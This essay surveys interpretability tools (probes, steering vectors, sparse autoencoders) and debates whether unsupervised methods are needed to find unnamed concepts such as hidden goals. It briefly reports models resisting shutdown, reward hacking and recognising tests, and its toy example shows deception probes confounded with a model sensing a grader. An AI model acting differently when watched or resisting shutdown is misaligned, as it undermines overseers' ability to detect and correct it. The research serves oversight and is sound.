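# Labels and unknown unknowns: whether interpretability needs unsupervised discovery

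## How probes, steering vectors and autoencoders use human labels

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, design its training but not the mechanisms that training produces, which they almost never understand. Someone who wants to check a model for dishonesty or a hidden goal can read what it writes, and can also use interpretability tools to examine the numbers it computes while writing.

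To build many of these tools, a person must first choose a concept and sort examples by it, for instance into honest and dishonest answers. These tools are called labelled methods. Researchers disagree about how much the need for labels limits them. Some argue that a labelled method can never find a goal that nobody thought to label, and that the field therefore needs unsupervised methods, which train without concept labels. Others reply that the concepts that matter for safety are mostly known, and that labelled methods handle those better and with fewer resources. Still others think interpretability is most useful for concepts that everyone can name but for which clean examples are hard to get. All three positions depend on details of how the tools work.

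### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, and the activation passed between layers is 12,288 numbers long.

A list of 12,288 numbers marks a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. In the stock example, used in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), subtracting the model's representation of "women" from that of "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so there seems to be one direction for gender, whatever the word. A single activation can lie more or less far along thousands of such directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a picture of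 the Matterhorn, which scores high on directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the name as covering a whole family of hypotheses. The weak version is enough for probes, steering vectors and autoencoders, as long as the concept someone cares about is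 one of the linear ones.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns the probability that a chosen concept is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is high on the examples with the concept and low on the rest. The trained w is a direction in activation space that represents the concept.

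*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. In its experiments, classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary from one layer to the next.

Training a probe requires what Sharkey and colleagues call a labelling function, a rule or person that assigns each example its value for the concept. *LPASS* (2025), a paper about finding security flaws in code, describes the targets of probes as characteristics "predefined and known in advance", such as the number of lines in a program. A small set of labels can be enough. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 50 synthetic texts that showed a concept and 50 that did not. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but to find out whether the model uses that information,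 researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations in order to change behaviour. The usual recipe is a subtraction:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. The labels are the same sort that a probe needs. A probe's weights w can also serve as a steering vector, and Fan and colleagues used them that way.

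Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They gave the model each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the letter of the other answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the question's topic and wording, which are the same both times. The letter still differs within each pair, and the activations split into an A group and a B group. The researchers also looked for a split by behaviour, and found one emerging about a third of the way up the layers.

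Llama 2 called eating only dessert at every meal a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added, and advised against it when the vector was subtracted. On multiple-choice tests, the results varied by behaviour. For corrigibility (roughly, accepting changes that people want to make to the model), adding the vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 in the larger of two models, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, adding the vector barely changed the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60.

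Steering also depends on the strength of the vector. The concept doesn't appear if the vector is too weak, and the answer becomes incoherent if it is too strong. Fan and colleagues tested 150 concepts on three small models. Across all the strengths they used, only about 11 to 23 percent of answers, depending on model and method, were coherent and expressed the intended concept.

Humans no longer have to write the labels themselves. In the pipeline that *PERSONA* (2026) adopts, a person still has to supply a description of a personality trait, but a language model writes the rest: five pairs of opposing instructions that bring out or suppress the trait, forty questions to ask under those instructions, and a scoring guide.

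### Sparse autoencoders

Reading an activation one number at a time requires no labels, but it often fails because a single number can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron, the unit behind one such number, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This works only if few of the concepts are active at once.

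A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes that assumption and tries to recover the directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each z is how strongly that direction is present, and nearly all the z's are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The dictionary usually has far more latents than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

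Two steps produce the sum. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and D and the offsets a and c all come out of training, and the columns of D are the directions d. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent. Without it, a dictionary this large could copy the activation unchanged, and we would learn nothing from it. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

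The penalty also shrinks all the strengths towards zero. Gao and colleagues dropped it. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. A newer variant, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, pools a batch of B activations and keeps the kB largest latents across all of them, so one token may use more than k latents and another fewer.

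These formulas contain no concept labels. Training an SAE requires activations from a large amount of ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and the GPT-4 dictionary was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. Before training, a researcher also chooses which layer to read, how many latents to allow and how sparse to make them.

### Naming the latents

Training an autoencoder produces a numbered list of directions, which are named afterwards. In the simplest procedure, someone collects the passages on which a latent is most active and looks for what they have in common. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from one trained on news headlines. One latent was active on headlines about marches, riots and silent demonstrations, and was named "protests or actions of dissent".

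Nobody can explain millions of latents by hand, so language models do it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first ran an SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For every latent, they then showed a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short explanation. In a separate prompt, they gave a language model the explanation and new excerpts, and asked it to guess which ones activate the latent. They scored each explanation by how accurate these guesses were. Writing the explanations cost about $200 per million latents.

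Projects differ in how they name latents. Paulo and colleagues drew excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, because names based only on the strongest cases tended to miss the weaker ones. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which had only 32 latents to name, gave GPT-5 the 15 responses with the highest activation for each. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. For example, one had no simple pattern in the texts that activated it, but switching it on made the model produce words about reputation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent to propose several competing explanations and write prompts that test them against each other. With any of these methods, the name is a hypothesis about the latent that can be wrong.

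### Before training or after it

With probes and steering vectors, researchers start from a human concept and look for a matching direction, whereas with an SAE they get the directions first and then work out which concepts they match. Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that take a known concept as input, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic, from tasks that produce concepts as output, such as finding which concepts predict that a headline will attract readers. Natural language autoencoders, which Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) train to turn an activation into text and back, also work without concept labels.

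The two orders overlap somewhat in practice. Contrast-consistent search, a relative of the probe, looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values, without using labels for which of the two is true. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it still needs a dataset of clear positive and negative cases. Labels can also be used after a dictionary is finished. Gao and colleagues searched their finished dictionaries for the latent that best predicted each label in 61 labelled datasets, on matters such as sentiment and language. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers commonly judge unsupervised methods by whether people can give the results coherent names, which reintroduces human concepts at the evaluation stage.

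### Four situations that get run together

How much the order matters depends on what the investigators already know and which examples they can get. A named concept is one they have in mind and could write examples for. Good labels are sometimes easy to get. For example, a clerk can sort letters into French and English at a glance, and can have a letter translated to get a pair that differs only in language.

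A concept can also have a name but lack the right data. Suppose a driving instructor wants to recognise nervousness from the way pupils handle the wheel. If every nervous pupil in his records is a beginner and every calm one has had thirty lessons, a rule fitted to those records may detect inexperience instead. He lacks isolating data, meaning examples in which the concept varies while everything correlated with it stays fixed. Records of a few calm beginners would help. Researchers sometimes construct such examples. To get a vector that separates "bank" from "treasury", *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds two lists of clue words that share the words that fit both (money, finance) and differ only in the words that tell them apart (teller, bonds). The paired questions of Panickssery and colleagues serve the same purpose.

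An unforeseen instance is a new case of a concept that already has a name. For example, a spam filter trained on emails about lottery wins and cheap pills might receive a fake parcel notice. Its makers never imagined that message, but they would recognize it as spam. Whether the filter catches it depends on whether the rule it learned generalizes to the new message. For a model, the equivalent might be a kind of lie that was missing from the examples of lying.

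An unnamed concept, or unknown unknown, is one that the investigators have not thought to look for. For example, a family that keeps getting headaches might check everyone's sleep, screen use and diet when the cause is carbon monoxide leaking from the boiler. If nobody in the house has ever heard of the gas, they won't think to check for it, however carefully they record the other factors.

The last two cases are easy to confuse. As a rough test, an example is an unforeseen instance if the investigators, on seeing it, would put it in a category they already have, and it involves an unnamed concept if they would need a new category. The answer depends on how broadly they defined their categories, so some examples will fall in between.

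Whether a concept is unnamed also depends on who is looking. A heating engineer would have tested for carbon monoxide on arrival. After her visit, it is a named concept for the family too, so they can buy an alarm for it and get labels. Pierucci and colleagues raise a stronger possibility, that a model might use distinctions for which no human has an adequate concept. They give the hypothetical example of an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" describes this feature only approximately. They show mathematically that there are more possible distinctions among internal states than there are finite descriptions, but leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models use any that people cannot describe.

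## The argument that labels presuppose the concept

The family with the leaking boiler might have owned an excellent smoke alarm. It would not have gone off, because smoke alarms don't respond to carbon monoxide, and a more sensitive one would have done no better. Some researchers think labelled methods are limited in the same way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A labelled method takes examples that someone has sorted into two groups and returns a direction that separates the groups.
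2. To sort the examples, that person must already have the concept that distinguishes them.
3. So a labelled method cannot propose a concept that the person lacks.
4. A model may have a goal or mechanism that nobody has thought to look for.
5. So investigators who use only labelled methods may miss it, however accurate those methods are.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and steps 3 and 5 are supposed to follow from them. The argument doesn't depend on weaknesses in current probes. More examples or a better choice of layer could make a deception probe more accurate, but even a perfect one would show only whether the model is being deceptive. Investigators might still notice the unexpected goal in another way, such as by reading the model's outputs.

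Step 4 is hard to deny because it requires only an ordinary kind of ignorance. Peng and colleagues explain what they mean by an unknown concept in a footnote added to the version of their paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, but may understand it perfectly well once it turns up. The concept need not be strange or beyond human grasp. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline. Similarly, investigators can be familiar with flattery and with exams and never suspect that one of them explains a model's odd behaviour.

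### Teaching something and proposing a concept

The premises support at most the claim in step 3, that labelled methods don't propose new concepts. People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion that labelled methods never teach anything new, which doesn't follow. Someone who already has the concept of sycophancy may still learn where in the model the distinction emerges by training a probe on every layer, or may build a steering vector and learn that adding it barely changes the behaviour.

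Even the weaker claim has exceptions. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The two kinds came from different datasets and also differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could partly rely on punctuation. The team found this with the help of an SAE, but thought they could plausibly have found it without one, given more time. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who commented on their write-up, cited evidence that ordinary linear probes can also be used to find such accidental correlations, and had become less impressed with SAEs partly for that reason.

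A direction that separates two labelled groups reflects every difference between them, including differences the labels weren't meant to mark. Someone who studies what the direction responds to may therefore find a concept they weren't looking for, such as brackets, which nobody had labelled.

### An example with two numbers

A toy model shows when this can happen. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (a, b). The first, a, is 1 when the model is deceiving the user and 0 when it is honest. The second, b, is 1 when the model represents that a grader is watching and 0 otherwise. The investigators have thought of deception and have not thought of graders, so they label only a. They subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one:

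v = (1 − 0, share of deceptive cases with b = 1 − share of honest cases with b = 1)

Suppose first that a and b are independent, with a grader present in half of the deceptive cases and half of the honest ones. Then v = (1, 0.5 − 0.5) = (1, 0). This is a perfect vector for deception, and it has no b component. More labelled examples, however many, would give the investigators no hint that the second number matters.

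Now suppose that b = 1 in 90 percent of deceptive cases and 10 percent of honest ones. The vector becomes (1, 0.8), and the dot product v·h gives each possible state a score for "deception":

| State of the model | h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no grader | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Honest, grader watching | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Deceptive, no grader | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Deceptive, grader watching | (1, 1) | 1.8 |

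An honest model that represents a grader scores 0.8 for "deception". The investigators might not notice this from the accuracy, because a cut-off of 0.9, halfway between the average scores for deceptive cases (1.72) and honest ones (0.08), still classifies all four states correctly. But two of the states are only 0.1 from the cut-off, so a little noise would produce errors.

Steering with this vector could do more harm. Subtracting v to make the model honest also lowers b by 0.8, which pushes the model towards representing that nobody is watching. The investigators have no reason to check how the model then behaves, because they don't know that b is part of the vector.

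A trained probe does better than a subtraction here. Since a predicts the labels perfectly, the probe can give b no weight. Real activations are noisier, which makes b useful as additional evidence. If each number has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard formula for separating two groups, gives a and b weights in the ratio 1 to 0.59.

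The contaminated vector is more useful for discovery than the clean one. An investigator who reads the honest passages with suspiciously high scores will find a grader in all of them, and may work out what b is. The clean vector produces no such pattern. So a labelled method can lead people to an unnamed concept only when that concept happens to correlate with the one they labelled.

An SAE trained on the same activations, with no labels, could return (1, 0) and (0, 1) as two separate latents whether or not a and b are correlated. It might not, because training may favour an extra latent for the pair when the two often occur together. If the directions all have length 1, rebuilding (1, 1) from the two separate latents adds 2 units of sparsity penalty, while one diagonal latent adds √2, or about 1.41. Either way, the latents have no names. Whoever names the second one can do so by recognising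 a grader in its passages, which is usually much easier than having to think of graders beforehand. In a real dictionary, they also need some reason to look at that latent among thousands or millions of others.

### How strongly researchers put it

Tom McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, objected on X when the Google DeepMind team wrote in 2025 that they would put less effort into SAEs. He said he preferred to talk about "interpreter models" in general because he cared more about the goal than any particular method. He called unsupervised learning "extremely powerful, and the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that finding unknown unknowns was still promising. He was disappointed about other hopes for SAEs, such as completely breaking down a model's activations into crisp concepts.

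Taken literally, McGrath's statement is the strong claim, which is false for the reasons above. But it was a remark on X rather than a careful formulation, and he may have meant new concepts in particular. The toy example fits that version better, since a labelled method finds b only by luck.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They write that when they audit a model, they often start with only a vague idea of why it did something, which is hard to turn into a precise question. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Explanations from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began. The researchers found it "difficult to imagine what question we could have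 posed to a supervised method" that would have led to the same observation.

Thinking to look for the user's language is perhaps less difficult than they suggest, since the model had replied in Russian. A probe for Russian might have shown how early the representation appeared, if someone had thought to run it on the beginning of the prompt. The example shows that an unsupervised method can save investigators from having to think of where to look, which is valuable, but it doesn't show the method finding a concept that nobody would have named.

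They give a second reason to use unsupervised methods, which would apply even to concepts that everyone already knows to look for. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. If someone asks it whether the user is Russian, it may say yes because the question makes that answer plausible. An NLA gets no such cue, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

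### Does sorting tasks by known and unknown concepts predict anything?

Peng and colleagues used their distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs to explain when SAEs work. SAEs had done worse than simpler methods on tasks where the concept was an input, and had done well on tasks where it was an output.

They also explain why this might be so. An SAE's reconstruction can't hold more information about a text than the original activation does, so a classifier trained on the original has at least as much information to use. A flawed latent also matters less when the task is discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only half of the surprising headlines. It would be a poor detector, but a researcher may still be able to use it to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis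 without the latent.

Still, the distinction between known and unknown concepts came after the results it explains, so it was bound to fit them. The ICML version is also more cautious than the 2025 one. It acknowledges increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts and discusses the view that the division is too strong. That is fair, but it means a new success with known concepts wouldn't count against the account. Discovery tasks are more informative, because the account predicts that SAEs have the advantage there.

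SAEs have had a new success with known concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited AxBench, the steering benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. They chose latents by checking which ones were active on posts with a given tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. With these latents, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because they kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag and so tested concepts that the SAE represents well. The SAE had already learned usable directions without labels, but the improvement came from using human tags to find the right direction for each known concept.

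The evidence from discovery is less comfortable for the account. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested a method called HARP, in which a language model acts as an agent with access to 26 million stored activations and the text around each of them. The agent receives the average activation of a passage that it can't read, and has to name the passage's five main concepts. It looks up the most similar stored activations, reads their texts and guesses a theme, such as music. It averages some of those activations to get a direction u of length 1, and removes that direction from the target:

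h′ = h − (u·h)u

Then it searches again with h′, so that the next theme can rank first. On summaries of US Congress bills and short Wikipedia passages, HARP's lists covered the main concepts 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as lists from an SAE or an activation oracle.

Here the concepts were outputs, and the SAE did worse. This result should be read with some caution. The subject of a Wikipedia paragraph is hardly an unknown unknown. The SAE was also a general-purpose one, whereas the SAEs in the headline studies that Peng and colleagues rely on were trained on the data in question. HARP also did badly on the bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to its database, and they gave the SAE no similar help because that would have required retraining it. They reasonably count this flexibility as an advantage of HARP. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar when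 they audited a model with a planted goal. NLAs helped the investigating agents, while SAEs did not reliably help them.

The distinction between inputs and outputs therefore works as a way to sort tasks, and researchers have used it beyond language. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites it in a study of image models that includes a case from ecology. But the prediction that SAEs will beat the alternatives whenever the concept is an output has already failed at least twice.

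### Letting a language model write the labels

HARP also points to an objection to the claim in step 2 that whoever sorts the examples must already have the concept. A language model can do the sorting instead of the investigators. It can propose thousands of candidate concepts and write examples with and without each one. The investigators then have a probe for each concept, and may learn from an active probe that the model they are studying represents something they had never considered.

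Labelled methods can handle long lists of concepts. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports a success rate above 90 percent when steering with vectors for 512 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, describes a pipeline that splits documents into chunks, tags each chunk, merges the tags into a library of concepts and trains a model to tag new text with those concepts. The company's language model Steerling-8B learned roughly 33,000 labelled concepts during its training.

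Peng and colleagues anticipate the objection in another footnote, on networks built around a list of concepts chosen in advance. They write that someone must still know the concepts beforehand, even if that someone is a language model. This is correct, but it is a large concession, because a language model was trained on text about nearly every concept that people have written down. The investigators are then no longer limited to the concepts they know themselves.

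The concession also affects step 4. That step was easy to accept because an unknown concept could be a familiar one that nobody had suspected. But a long list would contain familiar concepts, very probably including "a grader is watching", and with labels for b the investigators in the toy example would get a vector for it straight away. If defenders of the argument limit it to concepts that no list would contain, machine-written labels no longer answer it, but the defenders then have to show that models have such concepts and that some of them matter for safety.

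Some candidates are less exotic, such as a combination of concepts. The misplaced Russian answer involved a user who writes in English and whose "real" language is supposedly something else, and a list may contain both of these concepts but not their combination. A list of 33,000 concepts has about 544 million possible pairs, too many to write examples for. Another candidate is a quirk that one model picked up from an error in its own training data and that nobody has ever described. Labels written from text also mark only what the text reveals, and a model may represent that it is being graded when nothing in its output shows it. Investigators can tell the model in the prompt that it is being tested, but only once they have thought of grading.

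Steerling-8B gives some idea of what a long list of labels leaves out. Besides its labelled concepts, the model has room for roughly 100,000 that it learned without labels. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, from Guide Labs, includes a two-dimensional map where these concepts lie in different regions from the labelled ones, though next to them. This suggests that they aren't just copies of concepts on the list. The map is weak evidence of how much the list missed, because the designers provided the extra room in advance, and it doesn't show whether any of the extra concepts matter for safety.

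So machine-written labels weaken step 2 considerably for familiar concepts, but much less for combinations of concepts and for quirks of a single model. A list that a language model writes from general knowledge is limited to the concepts it happens to generate, whereas HARP's agent finds candidates by reading texts whose activations resemble the target. HARP does this without training anything or requiring anyone to choose a concept in advance. If this continues to work, the argument supports examining a model before choosing a concept, but not necessarily with a trained autoencoder. Some of the labelled lists in use also depend on autoencoders. For example, the concepts in AxBench, which researchers use to compare labelled methods with SAEs, are descriptions of SAE latents.

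## The reply that labelled methods are enough for most safety work

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then decided to work on them less. They still think SAEs are good for discovery. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the decision, lists things that SAEs and closely related methods have found, including a model's hidden goal and internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. But the team doubts that these findings justify the amount of work the field has put into SAEs.

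### Simple methods first

The team's advice depends on safety researchers mostly knowing what they want to check for. The behaviours the team considers worth studying include scheming, reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test). Researchers had discussed evaluation awareness for years before models showed much of it in 2025. The team largely assumes that most of the important dangers can be listed in this way, and doesn't argue for it at length.

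Once a danger has a name, someone can write or collect examples of it. The team found that this works better than searching an SAE's dictionary for a matching latent. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering vectors and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and trying something more complicated only when these fail. The team calls this method minimalism.

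Simple methods can also reveal unexpected behaviour. The team read through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for odd behaviour, and found the model writing lines like "My trust in reality is fading". By reading a model's reasoning, they also began to explain why it had resisted being shut down. So they use labels for dangers they can name, and often just read what the model writes to find the others.

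Nanda is closer to the advocates of unsupervised discovery than this may suggest. Marks put only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value in unknown unknowns. In an exchange with him, Nanda seemed to lean towards making discovery the field's central focus, though he could see good arguments either way. He had lost enthusiasm for SAEs because attempts to use them on practical tasks kept failing, researchers kept finding new defects in them, and the few successes outside discovery seemed contrived. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't have been so hard to find uses for them.

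### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

One of those practical tasks was detecting harmful intent in a user's request. Users can disguise a harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safety training, for example by asking the model to play a role. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a useful detector has to work on ones that weren't in its training examples.

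Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which used one of four jailbreaks. They included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a dangerous request after an instruction to only count its words. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included two new jailbreaks and new kinds of these harmless prompts, such as instructions to repeat the text in capital letters. They labelled harmful requests as harmful even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

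The team compared a dense probe, an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation, with sparse probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the sparse probes to do better on the new prompts, because a probe with fewer inputs should be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

The dense probe instead generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about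 half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. Performance fell by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had evidently discarded some information about harmful intent.

The result clearly favours the dense probe for detecting harmful requests, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general. The dense probe scored 0.999, so a rival could do little more than match it. The dense probe also benefited somewhat from the SAE, which the team had used to find and remove formatting differences that the probe would presumably have learned. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better sparse probes, and the team had also become less confident that it would.

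### Scarce, unbalanced and noisy labels

SAEs might still help when labels are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind result.

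The researchers imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary kinds of classifier and picks whichever does best on a validation set, which is data held back for making such choices. They recorded how well the chosen classifier did on separate test data, then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. If SAE probes were useful, the practitioner should do better with them available. With up to 1,024 balanced examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

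Making the data worse didn't change this. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers also tested noisy labels by flipping up to half of them at random. Noise in the validation set would have made the practitioner's choice unreliable, so they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. The SAE probe did no better on average.

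They also tried eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training ones, and the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. In one task, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99 scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it was not active at all on the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

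The SAE did have one advantage, which was its accuracy on mislabelled data. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and the labels often turned out to be wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25 percent of the labels. An ordinary probe also led the researchers to suspect the labels, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the SAE had never learned from the wrong labels. So an unsupervised method can be useful even for a named concept when some of the examples are mislabelled.

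### AxBench

The evidence so far concerns detection, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering. It tested 500 concepts at each of four places in two small Gemma models, using 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Language models wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each, so labels for one concept cost under a cent.

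They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
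| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

SAEs scored very badly on detection when the latent was chosen by its existing name. Choosing it with labelled examples instead closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. In most cases the dictionary apparently contained a usable latent, but the names were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor names explain part of the result.

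Word counts, which use nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914, so most of these concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary. That makes the benchmark a weak guide to concepts like deception, because deceptive and honest answers may use the same words.

Labelled methods did not always steer better than SAEs. The mean-difference vector did better than the SAE latent, but the linear probe's direction did worse, even though the probe was among the best detectors. Prompting did far better than all three. Wu and colleagues suggest that labelled methods and SAEs could complement each other.

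### Results since then

The steering result has since changed. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) filtered the AxBench latents by a score intended to predict how well each one steers. At one of the two layers tested, the filtered SAEs did better than every other method that changes activations, and at the other they reached 90.7 percent of the best method's performance. Jørgensen and Hansen later brought SAE steering close to LoRA's performance. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions.

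The claim that SAEs are bad at steering is therefore out of date. But both improvements came from choosing latents better, and Jørgensen and Hansen used labels to choose them. Their use of labels fits the pragmatists' advice to start from examples when the concept is known.

Less has changed in detection. Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months and found that newer designs did only slightly better, a difference that could have been chance.

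Some developers still use SAEs to watch for named dangers. *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that picked out latents for concepts including reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where such a latent's activity was in the top 1 percent. A developer who already has an SAE can add a concept by finding a latent for it, without building a dataset. The expense of SAEs is therefore a weaker objection for that developer than for one who would have to train an SAE first. But the summary doesn't compare the pipeline with probes for the same concepts, which might have done better.

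### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

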